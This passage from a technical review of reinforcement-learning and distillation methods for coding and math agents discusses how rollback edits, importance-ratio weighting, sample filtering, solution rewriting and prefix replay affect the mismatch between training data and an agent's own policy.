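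CLEANER probably has the opposite pattern when it keeps the old reasoning. The policy wrote that reasoning in the same context, so the reasoning has an ordinary level of surprise, and any extra surprise is in the code.

The wording of an edit can matter for training. A 4-billion-parameter agent solved 41.1% of test tasks when GPT-5.5 imitated the agent's style from examples, compared with 33.0% when GPT-5.5 wrote in its own style. But the score fell to 25.9% when the agent reworded the corrections itself. Ishmam and Marino suggest that this rewording can damage the reasoning, even if it makes the wording more familiar to the agent.

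*Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the edit. Another model corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to school mathematics problems with small, medium or large changes. With the smallest edits, the median correction had a log-probability 86 below that of the wrong answer it replaced, and with the largest, 433 below. Accuracy on the hard problems after training on the largest edits was less than half that after training on the smallest, and accuracy on other problems from the same benchmark fell from 91.6% to 80.7%.

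This fits the idea that training on unlikely text harms a model, but the larger edits also replaced more of the answer, so their low probability may not have caused the harm. Total log-probability is also misleading when answers differ in length. The benchmark's short solutions had a much higher total probability than the model's long wrong answers, yet training on the short solutions reduced performance on the other problems the most.

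Both papers show that training on unlikely text can give worse results, but they don't show whether an agent acts differently after reading such text. Neither measures how the model's entropy changes after it reads an edited step.

### Tool output and tracebacks

An agent's history already contains a lot of text the agent didn't write. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens an agent writes after each tool call. The rise was larger after search results than after Python output, which is often just a number. In a rewritten trajectory, the interpreter's output comes between the moved script and the agent's next words, so the output could hide any effect of the script. G. and Lindsey say they did not test this mixture of a model's own text and outside text.

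Tracebacks raise entropy too. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared turns from the same attempt by a 4-billion-parameter agent. The agent's entropy over the first 20 tokens was 0.24 nats higher after a tool error than after an ordinary tool result. Training with GRPO reduced the difference to 0.13 nats. Some of the increase is probably justified, since an agent has more to decide when its plan has just failed.

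These measurements cover the agent's immediate reply to an error, whereas the relevant behavior after a rollback comes one turn later, once a correction has worked. An older traceback might still raise entropy at that point. If so, deleting it would lower entropy, while the unexpected script would raise it. The available evidence is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### A test on rewritten trajectories

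No published study seems to have measured entropy after the edit in a rewritten training trajectory. Xu and colleagues report neither the surprisal of the moved script nor the agent's entropy afterwards.

A direct test would freeze one policy and collect crashes that it later fixed. For each crash, the researchers would build four histories that answer the same question and end with a working script and the same output:

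| History | Text before the output |
|---|---|
| Edited | The old reasoning and the moved correction |
| Natural | The old reasoning and a working script that the policy wrote there on its first try |
| Foreign | The old reasoning and another model's working script |
| Unedited | The crash, the traceback and the correction |

The policy would then write its next turn several times from each history, and the software would record the entropy of the first hundred or so tokens. Comparing the edited and natural histories would show the effect of moving the script. The foreign history would provide a reference for judging the size of that effect, and the unedited history would show the entropy when the error remains in the history.

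Natural scripts will be hard to find where they matter most. If the policy writes a working script on its first try 1% of the time, each example takes 100 samples on average, and some questions will yield none. The researchers should therefore also check, across all the edited histories, whether entropy rises the more unlikely the moved script is under the policy. They should measure the base model's entropy on the same histories too. If it rises just as much, the moved scripts might just be harder to continue from.

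All the histories should use the same harness, because the harness can affect how a model's entropy changes with the number of tool calls. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), Gemma-4-31B's average entropy fell as tool calls increased under one harness. Under another, in attempts that ended in a wrong answer, it peaked at an intermediate number of calls.

Higher entropy alone would not show that the edits do harm. To test for that, a developer could train two agents with the rollback and keep every corrected script in the update. For the first agent, a loss mask would exclude the turns that follow the most surprising scripts. For the second, it would exclude the same number of tokens from turns that follow randomly chosen scripts. If the first agent did better with the rollback off, the turns after surprising scripts would be poor training data, and the developer could mask them and still keep the corrections.

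## Ways to reduce the mismatch

A developer can reduce the mismatch without giving up edited histories. The mildest remedies leave each record as it is and change only how much its tokens count in the update. Others choose among unedited records, rewrite text so that the policy would be more likely to produce it, or have the policy write its own reply to a stored history. The corrected script from the earlier example is a useful test case for these remedies because the policy assigns it a probability of 0.01 in the edited history and 0.6 after the traceback.

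### Weighting and masking by the importance ratio

CLEANER's training framework, verl, already includes tools for data that the current policy did not produce. In its documentation, Li gives each token a weight

$$w_t = \min(\rho_t, C), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

with $C$ usually between 1.5 and 5. The cap stops a few tokens with very large ratios from dominating the update, at the price of some bias. It does nothing to small ratios, so a token with a ratio of 0.0167 gets a weight of 0.0167.

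A mask is stricter. It drops every token whose ratio falls outside a range such as 0.5 to 2. Both rules can also treat an attempt as a whole, using either the product of its token ratios or their geometric mean. The table applies them to an attempt of 7,000 tokens in which the token `int` has a ratio of 0.0167 and every other token has a ratio of 1:

| Rule | Typical limit | Weight of `int` | Weight of the other tokens |
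|---|---|---|---|
| Token weight | At most 2 | 0.0167 | 1 |
| Token mask | 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight from the product | At most 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Mask from the product | 0.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask from the geometric mean | 0.999 to 1.001 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean is 0.9994, just inside the range, but the same edit would fail the test in an attempt shorter than about 4,100 tokens. Li recommends this mask for long attempts.

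The token rules remove the action mismatch but not the prefix mismatch, and they suppress `int`, the only token in the script on which the policy had something to learn.

The product deals with both mismatches, at least approximately, and discards even more. In the earlier example, a group of 16 edited records contains about 11 copies of the script that the agent wrote after a crash. At a weight of 0.0167 each, these copies together count for less than a fifth of one ordinary record, and the mask drops all of them.

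Strict correction suits accidental changes better, because they contain no lesson to lose.

These rules need little extra computation, because the software already has both probabilities. However, the documentation reports no experiments, and Xu and colleagues do not report trying any of the rules. The same ratios could at least help a developer find extreme edits. Li also describes a test based on $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho_t)^2$, with usual limits of 1.5 to 3 for a single token. The test gives 8.4 for `int`, above those limits, so a developer could use it to list and inspect the corrections that the policy was least likely to write.

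### Selecting the cleaner successes

The filter that Shang and colleagues use changes no text and needs no new ratio. Out of 32 attempts at each question, it keeps half of the wrong ones at random and half of the correct ones, favouring those with a low penalty

$$p = p_{\text{err}} + p_{\text{format}}$$

Here $p_{\text{err}}$ is the share of the attempt's tool calls that failed, or 0.5 if it made no calls, so that avoiding the tool does not give a low $p_{\text{err}}$. $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the attempt contains no marked answer, and otherwise grows with the number of extra answers. The chance of keeping a correct attempt is inversely proportional to $p$.

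In the digit question, attempts 1 and 2 are both correct, but attempt 1 has a penalty of 0 and attempt 2 has a penalty of 0.5 because one of its two calls crashed. If the software keeps only one of them, it will almost certainly keep attempt 1. It then picks attempt 3 or 4 at random. The crashed script is therefore either left out of the update or appears only in attempt 4, where it receives −1. This explains how the filter can keep reducing tool errors after ordinary GRPO has stopped doing so.

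The policy produced every record the filter keeps, so there is no action mismatch. The batch is still skewed towards clean successes, but the skew has a limit. If the filter keeps half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones, no kind of history can become more than twice as common. In the earlier example, where the first script runs 20% of the time, the filter could raise the share of attempts with a clean first step to at most 38%, while the rollback raised it to 98%.

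The skew can still harm recovery. In the unfiltered group, the correction that follows the traceback receives +1 in attempt 2 and −1 in attempt 4, which roughly cancel. If the filter drops attempt 2 but keeps attempt 4, only the −1 remains, so the update discourages a good repair. More generally, successful recoveries become rarer in the batch while failed ones stay as common as before. Shang and colleagues do not measure how often their agent recovers from an error.

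The filter also can't supply a script that the policy hardly ever writes. If the policy writes the correct script directly after its reasoning 1% of the time, the script has a 15% chance of appearing in 16 attempts and a 28% chance in 32. CLEANER, by contrast, can place it in most of the records.

Doubling the sampling brought it to 16,384 attempts per training step. Based on Xu and colleagues' estimate of rollout time, this makes each step about 1.8 times as long. The filtered agent learned to write shorter attempts, which offsets some of the added time.

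Over 300 training steps, the filtered agent stayed ahead of an unfiltered agent on both AIME exams. The unfiltered agent made only 16 attempts per question, half as many as the filtered agent, and trained on all of them. The two agents were otherwise identical. Training the unfiltered agent on 32 attempts per question would have been a fairer test of whether selection helps more than extra data.

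Shang and colleagues also tried a finer filter that favoured correct attempts without repeated phrases, but scores fell. An agent that makes two similar tool calls may be checking its result, and their repetition test could not distinguish this from a model stuck in a loop.

### Letting the model retell an expert's solution

Rewriting can also reduce a mismatch that was there from the start. When a model trains on solutions by human experts or by another model, the whole text may be unlikely under its own policy. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, replace as much of this text as they can with the model's own. They apply three steps to each mathematics problem:

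1. The model tries the problem ten times. If any answer is correct, the software keeps one correct attempt at random.
2. If all ten fail, the model sees the expert's solution and tries ten more times, with instructions to solve the problem in its own way and not to copy. The software again keeps one correct attempt.
3. If these fail too, the expert's solution stays in the dataset.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of about 48,000 problems alone and another 24% after reading the solution. The remaining 16% kept the expert's text.

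The attempts from the first step have no action mismatch at the start of training, because the model wrote them from the problem alone. The retold solutions have a mismatch because the model wrote them with the expert's solution in its prompt but trains on them without it. The gain in log-probability was correspondingly larger on problems that Qwen solved alone, where replacing the expert's solution with Qwen's own raised the average for a response from −184 to −83. On retold problems, the average rose only from −281 to −259. These are totals for whole responses, so differences in length may account for part of the change.

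Zhao and colleagues tested the dataset with two training methods. One is ordinary fine-tuning. The other, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which reduces the influence of unlikely text. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
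| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten data | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT on expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT on rewritten data | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions made Llama worse than it was before training, while fine-tuning on rewritten solutions made it better. With Qwen and DFT, replacing expert solutions only where the model solved the problem alone raised the score by 2.2 points, and replacing them only where the solution was retold raised it by 1.8. Replacing both sets raised it by 5.4. The retold solutions were therefore useful even though their log-probability had barely improved.

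Zhao and colleagues present DFT's weight as an importance ratio with the denominator set to 1, the convention *ADHint* uses for copied text. This is a poor approximation for answers the model sampled itself, because their true ratio starts at 1. A token the model wrote with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3, although it needs no correction. DFT helps in these experiments, but it can't be because it removes the mismatch exactly.

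### Training the rewriter

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of prompting a model to retell an expert's solution in its own words. The resulting text is natural for a model that can see the solution, but the trained model will see only the question. The method therefore trains the rewriter with reinforcement learning and scores its text by how likely that text would be given only the question.

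The rewriter is a copy of the model with a small set of trainable parameters. It reads the question $x$ and the expert's solution and writes ten versions. For a version $y$, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1 + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{div}}\big)$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and another language model judges the reasoning to be sound, and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{div}}$ rewards versions that differ in meaning from the others. $r_{\text{dist}}$ depends on the average surprise per token under the original model $\pi_0$, which sees only the question:

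$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\ell-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\ell$ among the acceptable versions of the same solution. A version gets 0.73 if it is one standard deviation less surprising than average, and 0.27 if it is one standard deviation more surprising.

Wang and colleagues trained the rewriter on 50,000 problems and used it to rewrite the solutions to another 50,000, keeping the expert's text where the rewrite failed the check. They then fine-tuned three models on the result. To measure forgetting, they also tested the models on general knowledge and reasoning outside mathematics. SDFT, one of the methods they compare, has the model rewrite every solution with a fixed prompt. The table gives average scores in percent, with the mathematics score first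 and the general score second:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 16.4 / 32.8 |
| SDFT | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| *Mind the Gap* | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

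Models fine-tuned on the trained rewriter's solutions did nearly as well on mathematics as those fine-tuned on expert solutions, and lost much less of their general score (5–7% compared with 17–19%). The part of the reward that measures surprise mattered most for preserving the general score. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model's general score fell from 43.1 to 39.4, while its mathematics score fell by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence that the context in which one measures probability matters in practice.

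Training with the *Mind the Gap* method produced worse mathematics results than training on expert solutions for all three models, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues' baseline may explain some of the difference, because fine-tuning on expert solutions had harmed their Llama model. Rewriting may improve accuracy mainly when training on the original data harms the model. Its effect on forgetting is more consistent, since every form of rewriting in the table reduced forgetting. Even so, with the best method, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points on mathematics and lost 2.0 elsewhere, so a developer who cares equally about both would have gained almost nothing.

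Both methods handle single answers, without tools or observations. For a coding agent, their natural use would be to rewrite the reasoning before a corrected script. After a rollback, a rewriter could see the traceback and the correction and write reasoning that leads to the correction without mentioning a crash. The reward would measure how likely the reasoning and script are when the traceback is absent. This would reduce the action mismatch while keeping the lesson, and it would remove the stray remarks about errors that CLEANER leaves in. It would not reduce the prefix mismatch, because the history would still omit the crash. A check on the reasoning would be essential, since Ishmam and Marino's web agent did worse after it had reworded its corrections itself.

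These methods require considerable extra sampling. *Mind the Gap* samples up to 20 attempts per problem before training starts, and the trained rewriter requires a separate reinforcement learning run.

### Acting from a replayed history

Another approach keeps the stored history but discards the stored action. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a student agent with a larger teacher. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training is slow because each update needs new attempts in the environment. The paper's method, ReOPD, cuts off a recorded teacher trajectory before some turn and has the student write that turn. The teacher then gives probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. ReOPD never runs the student's action, so training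 needs no environment.

The student writes each action in the context where the update trains it, so there is no action mismatch, but the histories still come from the teacher. Liao and colleagues show that using the student's histories instead can cause a different problem, which they call the prefix trap. For example, if a student has made six confused edits to a program, the teacher's advice on the seventh may be poor because the teacher would never have got into that state.

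They express the trade-off as a bound. Let $R$ be the ideal training loss, measured on the student's own histories against perfect advice, and let $L$ be the loss that training actually uses. Then

$$|R - L| \le \sum_t \Big( 2B\,\text{TV}\big(d_{\text{student}}^t,\, \rho^t\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho^t}[\epsilon_t] \Big)$$

Here $\rho^t$ is the distribution of training histories at turn $t$, and $d_{\text{student}}^t$ is the distribution the student reaches by itself. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error from using the teacher's advice instead of perfect advice.

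The first term is zero for the student's own histories, but the second may be large, whereas the teacher's histories have a small second term and possibly a large first one. Suppose $B = 1$ and, at some late turn, the teacher's advice has an error of 0.5 on the student's histories and 0.05 on the teacher's, while the two sets of histories are 0.2 apart. The bound is 0.5 for the student's histories and $0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45$ for the teacher's. The teacher's histories have the better guarantee here despite being off-policy, but they may not work better in practice.

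The further a turn is into the teacher's trajectory, the less likely the student would have reached it. ReOPD therefore trains mostly on early turns, choosing turn $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$. In a long trajectory, the first three turns get 78% of the training and everything after turn 10 gets less than 1%. This reduces training where the mismatch is likely to be large, but it does not make the histories at any given turn more like the student's.

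On six mathematics benchmarks, ReOPD averaged 0.3 to 2.7 points higher than ordinary on-policy distillation across four student-teacher pairings. On search tasks, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. ReOPD made no tool calls during training and was at least four times as fast per rollout, or more than twice as fast including the time to record the teacher's trajectories.

In Liao and colleagues' results, the same 4-billion-parameter student gained 1.4 points with the strongest teacher, which scored 62.7, and 2.7 points with the weakest, which scored 49.9. These scores do not support their claim that the gains are largest where the gap between student and teacher is wide. The claim might still hold for the gap in token probabilities, which their theory uses.

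In another test, they kept the same teacher but took the histories from larger or stronger models. The student got worse, even though these histories presumably contained fewer mistakes. Liao and colleagues conclude that a teacher's advice is most reliable on histories the teacher produced itself. This is plausible, but histories from a stronger model may also differ more from the student's, which would also make the student worse.

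### When the tasks get longer

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, tested replay on tasks with many more turns, where it did much worse. They trained students on software engineering and web research and repeated each training run with three random seeds. In the online method, the student works through the whole task but trains on only one randomly chosen turn. Uniform replay does the same with recorded teacher trajectories, so the main difference between them is whose histories the student acts from. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified for two families of models, and on BrowseComp-Plus for one:

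| Training | Qwen3.5, SWE-bench | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 53.2 | 42.5 | 10.8 |
| Online, one turn | 57.7 | 47.1 | 20.3 |
| Uniform replay | 53.7 | 45.9 | 17.1 |
| ReOPD | 53.9 | 45.5 | 18.3 |
| CARE-OPD | 59.5 | 49.6 | 23.0 |

Students trained by replaying the teacher's histories scored 1.2 to 4.0 points lower than students trained by acting from their own. For Qwen3.5 on SWE-bench, this difference was almost the whole benefit of training. Because the student wrote its own actions in both methods, the comparison is unusually direct evidence of how much a prefix mismatch lowers performance without an action mismatch. Less varied data may explain part of the loss, since replay used only about half as many environment actions.

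CARE-OPD, Hou and colleagues' method, makes three changes. In 10% of the recorded trajectories, the student takes the first few turns before the teacher takes over, so that some histories contain the student's own mistakes. The method also ignores the responses on which the teacher is least certain, measured by the average probability of its most likely token. Finally, the teacher reviews each finished trajectory and selects the 40% of turns that later events showed to be important, such as a correct diagnosis or a successful repair. The student then trains on these turns without seeing what came later.

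The teacher was less certain just after it took over. In the first three turns, its average top-token probability was below 90% for 35% of responses, compared with 26% over all the turns after a takeover. This supports the prefix trap hypothesis, although a teacher's certainty is not a reliable measure of whether it is right.

On SWE-bench, adding student openings to uniform replay raised the score from 53.7% to 55.1%, and also ignoring uncertain responses raised it to 57.1%. Selecting turns in hindsight, without the other two changes, raised it to 57.3%. Training on a random 40% of turns gave no improvement, so the content of the selected turns must have mattered. Many of the selected turns came late in a trajectory, where ReOPD hardly trains.

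The selected turns include corrections and recoveries, with the error still in the history. CLEANER removes these corrections and recoveries from its training data. The two methods start from different data and have not been compared directly, but the result shows that training on well-chosen repairs can raise scores by several points.

CARE-OPD trained in 3.0 hours, compared with 5.5 for an efficient online method, and used 44% fewer environment actions. Its student openings come from the untrained student, so they represent the student's mistakes less well as the student improves. Collecting new trajectories would fix this but would take more time and environment actions.

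A coding agent could use a similar arrangement without a larger teacher. The policy would write a script from the clean history, and a copy of the policy with the traceback in its context would supply the target probabilities. After `print(sum(`, the copy would give `int` a probability of 0.6, and training would move the policy towards it. The policy would have written every token before that point itself, so there would be no action mismatch, and it would still learn to call `int`. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues test this. The arrangement would also share a weakness with the rollback, because if the copy had seen the right column name in an error message, the policy would learn to guess that name.

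### The remedies compared

The table adds four remedies from earlier sections: leaving some trajectories unedited, masking failed steps from the loss, rewarding valid tool calls with Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping, and storing the exact context of each turn. Only the weights and masks, the trained rewriter, and the unedited trajectories could be added directly to a rollback. The others mostly replace it or solve a related problem. The entries on recovery are largely inferences, because few of these experiments measured recovery.

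| Remedy | Action mismatch | Prefix mismatch | Recovery | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token weights or masks | Corrected, but most of the lesson is lost | Remains | No added practice | Almost none |
| Weights or masks from the whole product | Corrected, but most of the lesson is lost | Roughly corrected, with high variance | Unedited records count for relatively more | Almost none, but few edited records still count |
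| Selecting cleaner successes | None | At most a factor of two when half are kept | Fewer successful repairs in the batch | Twice the rollouts |
| Rewriting with a fixed prompt | Partly reduced | Remains if the history is edited | Untested | Up to 20 attempts per problem |
| Trained rewriter | Reduced further | Remains if the history is edited | Untested | A separate reinforcement learning run |
| ReOPD | None | Costly on long tasks | Practice only on the teacher's errors, mostly early ones | No environment during training, but needs a teacher |
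| CARE-OPD | None | Reduced | Practice on selected repairs, some after the student's errors | 44% fewer environment actions than online training |
| Some unedited trajectories | Remains in the edited share | Reduced | Some practice, less as errors become rare | None |
| Loss mask on failed steps | None | None from the mask | Practice remains | None |
| Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping | None | None | Practice remains, with less credit after errors | Almost none |
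| Stored turn contexts | Removes accidental mismatch | None added | Unaffected | More storage and more records per attempt |
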